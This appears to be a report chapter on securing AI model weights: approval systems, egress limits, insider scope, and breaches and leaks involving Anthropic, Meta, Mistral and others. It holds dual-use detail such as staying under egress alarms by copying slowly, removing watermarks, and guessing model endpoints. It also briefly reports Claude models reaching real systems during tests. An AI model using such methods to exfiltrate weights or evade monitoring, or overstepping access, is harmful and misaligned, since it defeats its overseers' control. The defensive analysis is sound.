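An Anthropic employee who needs access to model weights must authenticate with a hardware key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. The company does not say how long it lasts or who may approve. Suppose the small laboratory from the earlier examples builds a similar system and allows four hours:

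1. The pre-training engineer asks an approval service for checkpoint 41 and touches her hardware key.
2. She writes a justification, for instance that one part of the model has produced faulty values since Friday and she has to inspect it.
3. The service sends the request to a colleague who may approve access to base checkpoints. He reads the reason, calls her if it looks odd, and approves with his own key.
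4. The service gives her permission to read checkpoint 41 and records both names, the reason and the time.
5. Four hours later the permission lapses. If she needs longer, she has to ask again.

The storage system lets person *u* read file *f* at time *t* if and only if the approval log contains an entry (*u*, *v*, *f*, *t*₀), where *v* is the approver and *t*₀ the time of approval, such that

*u* ≠ *v*, *v* ∈ Approvers(*f*), and *t*₀ ≤ *t* < *t*₀ + 4 hours

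Someone who steals the engineer's session can use any permissions she holds at that moment, but can't make a new request without her hardware key.

Because access expires, employees usually hold no permission that a thief could steal. If 50 people had standing access, meaning permission they held all the time, a thief could use any of their sessions at any hour, for a total of 438,000 hours of exposure a year. If they instead made 200 four-hour requests a year between them, the exposure would fall to 800 hours. Expiry also reduces false alarms because there are fewer legitimate reads.

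Letting a permission expire doesn't recover a copy that somebody made while it was valid. At 10 gigabits a second, somebody could copy a 1-terabyte checkpoint 18 times in four hours.

### What a second approval stops

| Attack | Does two-party authorisation stop it? |
|---|---|
| A thief steals one employee's login and asks for the weights | Usually, because he also needs the hardware key and has to convince the approver |
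| One dishonest engineer asks for weights she doesn't need | Only if the approver questions her reason |
| Malicious software on her laptop waits until she has a genuine approval | No, although it has only four hours |
| Two employees work together, one asking and the other approving | No |
| An attacker finds a flaw in the approval system | No |
| An attacker takes over a program that already has permission to read the weights | No, because the program makes no request |

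The benefit against stolen accounts is easy to estimate. Suppose again that an attacker has a chance *p* of 1 in 1,000 of taking over any particular account in a year, and that *n* = 50 people can both request and approve access. With standing access he needs only one account, and his chance, worked out as for OpenAI's employees, is about 4.9%. With two-party authorisation he needs two, and his chance of getting at least two is

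1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ − *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ ≈ 0.12%

That is about 40 times lower. The real benefit is probably smaller, because an attack like Hacktron's can expose several accounts at once. An attacker with one account may also talk a busy colleague into approving.

Collusion is harder to prevent. The laboratory can have the service pick the approver at random from another team, so that a dishonest engineer can't choose her accomplice. But an approver from outside the project is less able to judge whether her reason makes sense. Busy approvers on any team may also stop reading the requests, as managers do in access reviews.

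A flaw in the approval system could be worse, because it could open every checkpoint without anyone's consent. An administrator who can rewrite the system's rules could do the same. The laboratory can compare the storage log with the approval log and raise an alarm when someone reads weights without a matching approval. This catches an attacker who bypasses the approval system, but not one who can make it issue false approvals. Anthropic requires extra reviews for some changes to its security code, and engineers must sign their changes cryptographically. Anthropic also uses Claude to help review routine changes, which saves time but gives attackers another system to try to fool.

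Anthropic's rule that a second person must approve access to the weights applies to employees, and the largest gap is probably access by programs. The inference service has to read the weights whenever it starts, including at night, so it can't wait for someone to approve. An attacker who controls such a program can therefore read the weights without a second person's approval.

### Egress limits

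An egress limit still works in that case, because the attacker has to get the file out of the network. It takes advantage of the size of the weights. A model with one trillion parameters, the individual numbers in its weights, takes up about 1 terabyte at one byte each. If a file has *S* bytes and the network has *n* exits that each allow *r* bits per second, copying it takes

*T* = 8*S* / (*nr*) seconds

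The factor of 8 converts bytes to bits. For a single exit, the times are:

| Speed limit | 1-terabyte model | Same model at half a byte per number | 1-gigabyte adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 13 minutes | 7 minutes | Under a second |
| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours | 1.1 hours | 8 seconds |
| 100 Mbit/s | 22 hours | 11 hours | 80 seconds |
| 10 Mbit/s | 9 days | 4.6 days | 13 minutes |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | 46 days | 2.2 hours |

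The third column gives the time if the thief first shrinks the file by storing each number less precisely, which halves the time but loses some of the model's quality. The last column shows why the limit protects large models better than small files. A thief could take a page of text describing a training method almost instantly at any speed in the table.

The speed at which a thief can copy data depends on the number of connections as well as the speed of each. If 100 machines each have their own 10 Mbit/s connection, a thief who controls all of them gets 1 Gbit/s and needs 2.2 hours instead of nine days. The laboratory therefore has to limit the total speed, and to do that it must first find every route by which data can leave. Anthropic says this work forced it to understand how data moves out of its systems and has improved its ability to detect attacks.

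A slow copy also gives the defenders time only if somebody answers the alarm. Suppose an alarm on Friday evening could go unanswered until Monday evening. To make the copy last longer than those three days, the total limit has to stay below

8 × 10¹² bits / 259,200 seconds ≈ 31 Mbit/s

A thief could stay well under the limit by copying data at 1 Mbit/s for three months. An alarm that reacts only to sudden bursts would miss this, so the software should also track the total sent to each destination over several weeks.

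Low bandwidth limits are practical for a chatbot because text takes up little space. If customers together receive a million words a second, at about six bytes a word, the text needs only 48 Mbit/s. A thief who hid the weights in 1% of that traffic would need more than six months to extract them. Images, video or large files would require much higher limits, and the thief could hide the weights in that traffic too.

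Anthropic also has to send its models to data centres run by other companies, and at 10 Mbit/s each delivery of a 1-terabyte model would take nine days. It presumably has a faster route for approved transfers, which would be an obvious target for a thief. Anthropic doesn't explain how it handles this, but it said in 2025 that it was still reducing the "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls. The bandwidth limit also doesn't stop a thief from carrying a disk out of the building.

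In May 2025 Anthropic described its egress limits as preliminary and expected them to become low enough "over time" to make undetected theft very difficult. It has not said what the limits are, so the 10 Mbit/s in the table is only an illustration.

### The insiders outside the standard

Version 2.2 of the policy took effect on 14 May 2025, the same month Anthropic activated level 3. It narrowed which attackers the security standard covers by excluding what Anthropic calls sophisticated insiders.

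An insider is sophisticated if he has standing access to systems that process model weights, or can request time-limited access to them. Everyone else is a basic insider. The name "sophisticated" is misleading because the definition doesn't consider skill. At the small laboratory, any engineer who may request checkpoint 41 would count as sophisticated, however clumsy, and the rest would count as basic.

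The standard covers employees who would have to break in to reach the weights, but not those who can request access. Two-party authorisation still applies to the second group, but Anthropic doesn't promise that it will stop them. The standard does cover a criminal who steals such an employee's login, because the employee isn't complicit.

The exclusion matters because people with legitimate access commit many of the thefts that companies discover. Linwei Ding had permission to read the Google files he stole, so someone who stole weights from Anthropic in the same way would fall outside the standard. Anthropic promised to strengthen its protection against such people as it prepared for higher levels, and listed this as future work when it announced the new measures.

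The standard also excludes states that target Anthropic specifically, as well as about ten other groups that have state-level resources and can exploit previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic reasons that the model should not make these groups much more dangerous than they already are. That is reasonable for governments, given the weapons they can already build, but it doesn't explain why the standard excludes insiders, who may have no such resources and could sell the weights to anyone. The policy's summary mentions none of these exceptions and promises a high level of protection against "non-state attackers".

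### The argument over cloud providers

The new wording started a public argument about Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose data centres run Claude for customers. Critics reasoned as follows:

1. The standard promises protection against corporate espionage teams.
2. Copies of the weights are on machines that these three companies control, and all three have a commercial interest in rival AI models.
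3. A skilled team with physical control of a machine and support from its own executives could probably extract the weights from memory.
4. Anthropic is therefore breaking its promise, unless the people at these companies count as insiders. If they do, the exclusion leaves the cloud providers' staff uncovered as well.

Anthropic staff gave answers that are hard to reconcile. One answer was that the May change put the critics' scenario outside the policy. That answer seems to treat the providers' staff as insiders. A later answer was that only people with authorised access to the weights count as sophisticated insiders, so the policy still covers a technician who can touch the machines but lacks that authorisation. An employee said the company believed it was highly protected against such a technician, but did not know every detail of how the company had checked its partners. A security executive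 added that level 3 protections apply in every cloud, without exception.

The policy's wording partly supports each side. The footnote defining insiders is attached to the words "internal employees", which most people would take to mean Anthropic's own staff. On that reading, a technician at Amazon is an outsider and the standard covers him. But the footnote refers to access to "systems that process model weights", not authorised access to the weights themselves. If the technician did count as an insider, the literal definition would exclude him from the standard. Anthropic's later answer is sensible, but it isn't in the policy's text.

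An attack ordered by a provider's leadership may be out of scope, while a theft by a few of its employees is in scope. The exclusion covers the ten or so groups with state-level resources, and Anthropic could argue that companies of this size are among them. Critics reply, correctly, that a provider wouldn't need to exploit an unknown flaw because it already has the machine, but the exclusion depends on a group's capabilities, not its methods.

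Theft ordered by a provider's leadership is also unlikely, because it would be a serious crime against a customer and discovery could cost far more than the weights are worth. Individual employees are a more realistic concern. Anthropic requires its partners to use equivalent controls, including role-based access, protection against insiders and access logs. Amazon designs its main servers so that its staff cannot log in and read customers' data, and NCC Group, a security consultancy, found no gaps in that design. NCC Group's finding doesn't settle whether a team could extract weights from every kind of AI machine in all three companies' data centres. The critics have not shown that anyone could, so the alleged breach remains unproven.

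### New measures and softer promises in 2026

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and now sets many of its security goals outside that policy. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, updated on 19 October, the company promises to keep protections at least as rigorous as those of level 3 for its most powerful models. It hopes and expects to remain highly protected against most attackers, but says it cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. That is realistic, since attackers improve, but it makes it harder for outsiders to hold the company accountable.

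The roadmap's main security goal is to complete a "strong majority" of a list of improvements by 1 July 2027. Anthropic withholds parts of the roadmap from the public, partly to avoid helping attackers, so outsiders may find it hard to judge whether it has met this goal. The date also looks late, because Anthropic thinks AI could fully automate or greatly accelerate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. Version 2.2 of the policy would have required protection against theft by states once a model could dramatically speed up AI development. For a similar stage, the roadmap lists the projects Anthropic expects to have completed, but not the attackers it expects to keep out.

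A second goal deals more directly with insiders. By 1 January 2027, Anthropic wants to keep central records of all its critical development work and use AI systems to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or other AI systems. These searches could reveal an engineer who requests weights unusually often.

Anthropic has also tested isolated networks, which have no connection to the outside and in effect reduce the egress limit to zero. In May 2026 it doubted they would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much they would slow its work, and planned to put some inference systems in isolated environments soon. It had given less attention to physical security, which matters more once a thief can no longer use the network.

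Anthropic has reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data. It has also set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists these among the changes already in place. Most of the changes date from a company-wide effort that began in April, when about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work. Anthropic published the list on 31 August, a month after disclosing that Claude models had gained access to real computer systems during tests.

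The first of these measures shows that the 2025 approval system had not ended standing access. Programs need standing access, and some administrators may have kept permanent access to the machines while other staff had to request access to the weights. Anthropic doesn't say how many accounts it removed or how many remain.

Blocking outgoing traffic by default complements a speed limit. A speed limit slows a transfer to any destination, whereas the block stops it unless an administrator has approved that destination:

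allow if destination ∈ approved destinations, and total speed ≤ limit

The list of approved destinations has to be precise. Ding sent Google's files to a personal account on Google's own cloud, which a rule approving the whole cloud service would have allowed. Approving only the company's own accounts would have stopped the transfer. The block also helps against a Claude model that tries to contact outside systems on its own, a risk that Anthropic now considers alongside theft.

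### What outsiders have checked

Anthropic reports several outside checks, but most don't show how well the weights are protected. Auditors have certified the company under general standards such as ISO 27001 and SOC 2 Type 2. These certificates show that a company has a security programme and follows its procedures, but not whether a skilled thief could copy a model.

Outside auditors also examined the initial design of the level 3 controls and suggested important improvements. Anthropic's 2025 report doesn't name the auditors or reproduce their findings. The company also hires people to attack its systems and rewards outsiders who report flaws, but the report includes no results from either. The evidence for its descriptions of two-party authorisation and egress limits is therefore mainly Anthropic's own account.

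Press coverage of the measures Anthropic announced in August 2026, such as eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* (2026), summarises the company's post without testing it. Anthropic plans to work with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, on an independent review of the incidents in which Claude reached real systems. Whether an intruder could take the weights is a separate question.

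Anthropic has a good reason for publishing so little, because a thief who knew the exact egress limit could copy the weights slowly enough to stay under it. But an independent tester could keep the limit secret and still report whether a simulated theft succeeded.

### Cathedral's intrusion in October 2026

In early October 2026, the security start-up Cathedral Systems told Anthropic that it had entered the company's internal systems. Cathedral was taking part in a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws in Anthropic's systems. Former members of the US Department of Government Efficiency founded the start-up, which specialises in cyber operations for the US government and military. OpenAI has since agreed to work with it.

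The details come from a *Washington Post* report on a draft of Cathedral's findings, and other outlets have relayed them. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that Cathedral's AI agents found a way in through flaws in other companies' business software. The 12 hours do not include earlier attempts. Anthropic says the researchers first spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia.

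| | Cathedral's account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| Systems reached | Internal data and messaging systems | A "limited set" of sales, human resources and IT systems |
| Information within reach | Meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages, some about advanced models | Business contacts of some customers and partners, and basic account records |
| Weights and source code | No reported claim to have reached them | Not reached |
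| Behaviour of the researchers | They kept access to data to a minimum | They broke the programme's rules and did not disclose everything they did |

Anthropic has confirmed the intrusion and the kinds of system involved, but BigBang News' *Hackeo a Anthropic* (2026) notes that the company has not confirmed Cathedral's list of information. Anthropic says its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws, and it kept the affected services off until their suppliers confirmed the fixes. UA.News' *Cathedral startup gained access to Anthropic data in under 12 hours* adds that Anthropic informed federal officials.

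Both companies have an interest in how people see the case. Cathedral sells protection against such attacks and has contracts with three federal agencies, while Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public. Alex Stamos, chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's findings and called them serious. He said that connecting outside applications to company systems is difficult for the whole industry, but that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

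His review supports the claim that the intrusion was significant, but it can't show whether the weights were safe, because that would require Anthropic's own logs. If Cathedral concealed some of its activity, as Anthropic says, those logs are the only good evidence. There is no sign in these reports that the researchers tried to bypass the two-party authorisation or the egress limits.

Those controls would have done little to protect the information that Cathedral says it found. Slack messages are small enough to copy out quickly even at 10 Mbit/s, and a connected business program can normally read data without a second person's approval each time. Anthropic's 2025 report had already listed outside services as a possible route for theft. eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* says that earlier in 2026 the company investigated a report of unauthorised access to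 Claude Mythos Preview through a supplier's environment. Giving suppliers' programs narrow roles and short-lived tokens would help more.

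## Access given to outsiders in the LLaMA and Claude Mythos Preview cases

AI developers often give outsiders access to models that the public can't use. In February 2023 Meta began sending the weights of its LLaMA language models to approved researchers, and a week later anyone could download them. In April 2026 people without permission used Claude Mythos Preview through an Anthropic supplier's systems. Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of hearing about it. This was possible only because they had been sending requests to the model and never had a copy of its weights.

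### How LLaMA became public in a week

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 as four models with between 7 billion and 65 billion parameters. Researchers at universities, public bodies, charities and company laboratories could apply for the weights:

1. The applicant filled in an online form about their work and accepted a licence for non-commercial research only.
2. Meta considered each application individually.
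3. An approved applicant received an email with a signed link and pasted it into Meta's download program.
4. The program fetched the files, and the applicant now had a complete copy.

On 3 March somebody posted a torrent of the files on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Torrents have no central server. Each person who downloads the files also passes pieces of them to others, and their computer checks every piece against a list of hashes, so everyone received an exact copy of what the first person shared. Somebody then proposed adding the torrent's address to Meta's instructions on GitHub, supposedly to save Meta bandwidth.

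Meta never named the source of the LLaMA leak. It was most likely an approved applicant, but it may have been someone who obtained an applicant's link. The four models have about 117 billion parameters in total. At two bytes per parameter, that is 235 gigabytes, which takes about five hours to download over a home connection of 100 megabits a second.

All of Meta's controls applied before the fourth step. Meta could cancel a link or reject the next applicant, but neither would affect copies that people had already downloaded. It sent copyright notices to sites that helped to spread the weights, including GitHub, but these made the files only slightly harder to find. It is unclear whether copyright protects weights, because a training program produces them rather than a person. A site that blocked the files by their hashes would also have missed compressed copies. Within days of the leak,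 the programmer Georgi Gerganov had published software that ran a compressed version of the smallest model on a laptop.

Checking applicants more carefully would have helped less than it seems. With invented figures of 1,000 recipients and a 1 in 200 chance that each passes the files on, the chance that at least one does so is over 99%. In June 2023 the US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote a letter telling Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, that the company should have expected LLaMA to spread.

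Meta responded to the first reports of the leak by saying that some people had tried to get round the approval process, but that its approach still balanced responsibility and openness. It kept giving models to approved researchers, and in July 2023 it released the next version, Llama 2, to almost anybody who accepted the licence, including most businesses, so it evidently did not regard the leak as a disaster. Sending out the files also helps research, because people who have the weights can inspect them, retrain them and repeat an experiment years later, and a hosted service rarely allows all of that.

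### The marked copy of Mistral's model

On 28 January 2024 an anonymous account uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face. Users noticed that its answers resembled those of Mistral Medium, which the French company Mistral sold only as a hosted service. Three days later Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, said that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked an old model, which Mistral had made by retraining Llama 2. Mensch suggested on the model's page that the uploader consider crediting Mistral, but he did not demand the model's removal.

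Mensch also said the leaked copy was watermarked, meaning that Mistral had hidden a mark in it. He didn't explain the method or say outright that the mark had led Mistral to the customer, but that is the most likely explanation for how the company traced the leak so soon.

One way to mark weights is to give each customer *c* a secret sequence *s* of +1s and −1s, as long as the model's list of weights. The developer adds a tiny amount *ε* times the sequence to the original weights *w* before sending the file. If a copy *w′* turns up in public, the developer computes a score for every customer:

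score(*c*) = (1/*N*) Σ (*w′*ᵢ − *w*ᵢ) *s*_c,ᵢ

Here *N* is the number of weights. The score is close to *ε* for the customer whose copy leaked and close to zero for every other customer, because the pluses and minuses cancel out when the sequence is wrong.

Whoever uploaded Miqu shared a version that stored each weight less precisely, and the rounding errors could easily be 1,000 times larger than the mark. But these errors also mostly cancel out, and their typical effect on the score shrinks with the square root of the number of weights, *N*. With 70 billion weights, the right customer's score would still be about 265 times larger than the typical error.

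Two customers can remove the marks by comparing their copies and averaging out the differences, and heavy retraining may blur them. A mark identifies a customer's copy, but it may not show who leaked it, since many of the customer's employees may have been able to open the file. The mark may deter a customer from sharing the file, but it doesn't help recover a file that has been shared. Meta has not mentioned putting such a mark in the copies of LLaMA it sent to applicants.

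### Two accounts of the Mythos Preview incident

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It offered the model only to selected partners, such as Apple, Amazon and Cisco, because it considered the model powerful enough to enable dangerous cyberattacks. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), published on 21 April, reports that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model regularly since the day it was announced. Bloomberg relied on documents and one unnamed person. That person also provided screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

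The group used the login of a forum member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, reports that they guessed Mythos Preview's location. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* adds that they worked it out from the names of earlier Anthropic models, which they knew from data stolen from Mercor, a company that recruits people to train AI. They asked Mythos Preview for harmless things such as simple websites, apparently so that Anthropic wouldn't notice them. According to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, Bloomberg's source said the group could also use other unreleased Anthropic models.

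Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, describes how a few contractors exploited a flaw in a platform for collecting training data and obtained an API key, an access token for sending requests to a model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) and ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) both summarise the incident.

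| | Bloomberg's reporting | Anthropic's Risk Report |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Members of a private forum, one of whom worked for a contractor | A few contractors at data-labelling companies |
| How they got in | The contractor's login and a guessed address | A key obtained through a flaw in the platform |
| How long | From launch day, and still regularly when the article appeared | Several weeks in all, and roughly two with Mythos Preview |
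| Which models | Mythos Preview and other unreleased models | Several outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview |
| How it ended | Anthropic was investigating | After an outside tip in April, Anthropic contained it within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day |
| What they did not reach | Anthropic had no sign of activity beyond the supplier's systems | Weights, customer data and Anthropic's core networks |

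The two accounts probably describe the same event. Two weeks from 7 April is 21 April, the day Bloomberg published. Both accounts involve contractors, several models and a supplier's systems. The tip may have been Bloomberg's request for comment. If the events were separate, outsiders would have reached the same restricted model through suppliers twice in one month, each time for about two weeks.

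Neither summary of the Risk Report connects the incident to Bloomberg's article, though, and one account involves a guessed address while the other involves a flaw in a data platform. These could be the same method if the flaw was that the platform would issue a key for any model whose name a contractor could supply. Anthropic also withheld parts of the Risk Report from the public, so there may have been a second incident.

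The people who responded did well to take only 90 minutes, but Anthropic's monitoring did less well. Mythos Preview had been accessible for about two weeks by then, and Anthropic learned of it from an outsider.

### The filters that were off for the contractors

Mythos Preview was running without its biological filters, which normally block requests for help with biological weapons. A larger failure affected the same human feedback platforms, where contractors write and rate answers for training. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant only for internal use switched off the filters for all contractor traffic. About 50,000 people had access and exchanged roughly 133 million messages with the models. The setting also switched off the record of what the filters would have flagged, according to The Next Web.

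Suppliers, not Anthropic, had vetted these people, and many had no screening that could have kept out someone looking for help with a weapon. Anthropic admits that such a person could probably have been hired.

Because Anthropic had kept the conversations rather than only the filters' alerts, it could have a Claude model search them afterwards. The search flagged 1,197 conversations, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which people tried to provoke harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is reassuring about those contractors, provided the search caught most of the conversations that mattered.

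### What Mercor lost

Mercor's recruits write and judge training material for several AI companies, which made it a good target. Tom's Hardware reports that a hacking group called TeamPCP tampered with LiteLLM, an open-source tool that Mercor used, and that another group, Lapsus$, then used the compromised tool to break into Mercor. The intruders allegedly took about 4 terabytes of data.

The stolen files included the profiles and personal details of people Mercor had recruited, some of whom have sued. Mercor also handled data from AI companies, and Meta paused its contracts with Mercor. Outsiders don't know exactly which training material the intruders copied. A competitor can learn what a developer is trying to teach its next model from a set of expert answers and the instructions for judging them, and neither the developer nor Mercor can take back that information once it has been copied.

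If Bloomberg's source is right, Mercor's loss also helped the people who found Mythos Preview by exposing the format of model names. The format became useful when somebody combined it with a working login, though a reviewer deciding what to protect would probably have ranked it last.

Tom's Hardware traces the chain one step further back, to doubtful security credentials that LiteLLM had obtained from a company called Delve. These may have led customers to trust LiteLLM, but they don't explain how anyone broke into it.

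### A key can be cancelled

The people who used Mythos Preview could do much less than those who downloaded LLaMA:

| | A copy of the weights | A key to a hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| What the holder can do | Run the model, retrain it, remove its safety training and pass it on | Send requests, as far as the key allows |
| What the developer can see | Nothing | Every request, if it keeps logs |
| How the developer can end it | It can't | Cancel the key |
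| What the holder keeps afterwards | The whole model | The answers already received |

A model's answers can be valuable because somebody can collect them and train another model on them, which is called distillation. In the commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) considers this the main worry about the contractors' key, well ahead of biological weapons. Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it yields roughly 10,000 conversations or more and clearly improves the other model at high-risk tasks. Over two weeks, that is about 30 conversations an hour, which a simple program could manage. Nobody has reported that the contractors tried it. Anthropic was able to review the logs because each request had gone through a system it could examine.

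Hosting is therefore the safer way to give outsiders access to a sensitive model if they need only its outputs. If they need to study the weights, the developer can let them work on its machines, where its controls on access and outgoing data still apply. This is slower for the researchers and more expensive for the developer, which has to supply the processors. Meta could have offered this in 2023, but only to far fewer people.

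### Rules for a supplier's access

Suppose the small laboratory from the earlier examples hires a company to rate the answers of its unreleased model, *Next*. Giving the company's staff one shared key would be easiest, but nobody could then tell who had made a request, as with Hugging Face's old organisation tokens.

The laboratory should instead issue a separate identity to each rater and list the models that rater's task requires. The server accepts a request if and only if

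person ∈ current raters, model ∈ assigned(person), and time < expiry of the key

In the case Bloomberg describes, the second condition would have mattered most. The contractor's login was genuine, so authentication worked as designed. Even if the group had known the exact address of Mythos Preview, the server should have refused them, because nobody had assigned that model to that contractor and knowing an address should never count as permission.

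An address is easy to guess once somebody knows the pattern. If the laboratory names its models by family, size and release date, with three families, four sizes and 365 possible dates, there are 4,380 names, and a program that tries ten a second gets through them in about seven minutes. If a stolen document reveals the family and size, the program needs 37 seconds. The laboratory could use a long random name that nobody can guess, but that can also leak, through a browser's history or a message to a colleague. It is more useful to return the same error for a forbidden model as for one that doesn't exist, so that guessing doesn't reveal what the laboratory is working on.

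Keys should also expire quickly, though this is a weaker defence against contractors who can exploit a flaw repeatedly. If each key lasted an hour, they would have had to fetch 336 to keep access for two weeks. A program can do this automatically, although 336 requests are easier to notice than one. The laboratory can also accept keys only from the supplier's own network, so a member of an outside forum couldn't use one from home unless the contractor relayed the requests.

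Finally, the laboratory needs a log that it can read without asking the supplier. The supplier may not notice misuse, and it has a commercial reason to play down any it notices. If the laboratory's own server records each person, model and request, it can raise an alarm the first time a rater asks for a model outside their assignment. As with the decoy file, few of these alarms would be false. The laboratory should also keep the text of the conversations, at least until it has checked them.

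Training material needs a slightly different rule because the supplier's staff have to create it. They can do so in the laboratory's storage, so that an intruder at the supplier finds only the pieces open at that moment. Suppliers may resist, since working in a dozen customers' systems is more trouble than using their own. As a compromise, the supplier could keep its own platform but delete each batch after delivery. The list of current raters is also hard to maintain when 50,000 workers come and go, and a supplier that updates it once a month will leave former workers with access for weeks.

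### Leak, theft and unauthorised use

News reports often call all of these cases leaks, including the one in which no file left the company. The cases differ in whether the outsider obtained the weights and whether somebody had permission to hold the copy the weights came from.

In a leak, someone with permission to hold the weights passes them to people without it. Miqu was a leak, and LLaMA almost certainly was too. In a theft, someone who never had permission takes a copy. In unauthorised use, someone runs the model without obtaining the weights, as happened with Mythos Preview. Stronger logins can stop many thefts, but they would not have stopped either leak.

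On 6 October 2022 an intruder broke into the GitHub account and other repositories of NovelAI, a company that sells AI-generated stories and pictures, and stole files. A torrent of the files, including the weights of NovelAI's image models, appeared shortly afterwards, and hobbyists were soon running the models on their own computers.

### Whether anybody has confirmed a theft of weights

The company NovelAI confirmed a break-in, and anybody could download its model weights. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with guidance from more than 100 experts, reportedly states that nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights by December 2025. That claim is hard to defend if it covers every AI model.

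The claim is still defensible on two narrower readings. First, NovelAI publicly admitted losing software and source code, so a strict reader can say that it confirmed only the theft of its code and that other people discovered the weights. Second, the review by Bengio and colleagues covers general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do a wide variety of tasks, and especially the risks from the most capable ones. A specialised image generator from 2022 arguably falls outside that scope. The claim seems right for the most capable general-purpose models, since LLaMA and Miqu were leaks and the files Linwei Ding stole from Google contained no weights.

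In 2023, security researchers at Lasso used an exposed token to download a private Microsoft model. This was unauthorised copying of weights by any ordinary definition, but most people would call it a test because the researchers reported it to the companies concerned.

In intrusions disclosed in 2026, Hugging Face lost internal datasets and credentials, Hacktron reached OpenAI's code, and Cathedral reached business systems at Anthropic. None of the three affected companies has reported that anyone copied the weights of a leading model. The contractors who used Mythos Preview did not obtain its weights.

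This is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. A company may not notice a theft, or may notice and keep quiet, as OpenAI did for more than a year after the intrusion into its messaging system. A thief who wants to use a model privately has no reason to publish it, so the thefts that become public are probably the least professional. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic believes that no leading developer can yet defend against the most capable states or its own most trusted insiders. It also expects weights to become more tempting to steal as it makes distillation harder and checks its customers more strictly.

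## What RAND, the EU and US states ask of developers

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) introduced a scale for how well a company protects its weights. It sorts attackers into five grades, from amateurs to the most capable states, and sets a security level for each. The European Union (EU) cites the report as guidance in a code of practice for AI developers, though the scale has no legal force. California and New York have passed laws requiring large developers to publish how they manage serious risks.

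### Attacks and attackers

The RAND team interviewed more than 30 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry, and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights:

| Group | Number of methods | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Using a software flaw that its maker doesn't know about |
| Stealing or misusing logins | 4 | Finding an exposed password |
| Breaking the access control system | 4 | Exploiting a fault in its encryption |
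| Going round the access control system | 3 | Finding a less protected copy |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Distillation |
| Unusual routes to data or networks | 3 | Picking up signals that leak from equipment |
| Physical access | 7 | Breaking into a data centre |
| Suppliers | 3 | Attacking a company that holds the developer's information |
| Recruiting or pressuring people | 5 | Bribery |

Eleven of the 38 methods directly target logins and permissions. An attacker who recruits an employee with legitimate access doesn't have to defeat either. He can hide who he works for and invent a story that suits the employee's opinions. For example, an employee who thinks her company is too secretive might give files to someone posing as a campaigner for openness.

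The experts scored how feasible each method was for each grade of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), assuming that the victim was an average technology company with basic protection. RAND used the scores to decide where each defence belonged. As a starting point, a defence against method *m* went into the level

min {*k* : score(*m*, *k*) > 1}

where *k* is the grade of attacker. A defence against an attack that only states can carry out therefore appears at level 4 or 5. Eight of the 38 methods were probably out of reach for the three lower grades but feasible for at least one of the two higher ones. The scores are rough averages of opinion, and the experts disagreed much more about states than about criminals.

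### The five security levels

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main access controls it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Access by role; multi-factor login, including codes by text message; a log of which account opened the weights and when |
| 2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort or have no particular target | Weights on servers only; hardware keys; frequent removal of unneeded permissions; logs that nobody can edit |
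| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Restricted interfaces instead of direct reading; caps on the number of people with access; no standing access; two-party approval of changes to sensitive code |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Isolated storage; limits on outgoing data built into the hardware; a delay, for example 24 hours, before changes to the interface code |
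| 5 | Most of the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | Sealed devices or a completely isolated network; nobody works with the weights alone; no way to recover a lost key |

Each RAND security level has a goal and a list of measures. The goal of level 3 is to make theft by a criminal syndicate unlikely, and the list is the experts' estimate of the minimum needed to achieve that. A company that has adopted every measure could still miss the goal, for instance because somebody left a copy of the weights on a forgotten server. When a company claims to meet level 3, outsiders should therefore ask whether it means the goal or the list.

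The experts mostly agreed on the measures listed for levels 1 and 2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the level 3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach level 5.

RAND's level 3 is the first of its levels to cover insiders. It covers more of them than Anthropic's level 3, which excludes employees who can request access to the weights.

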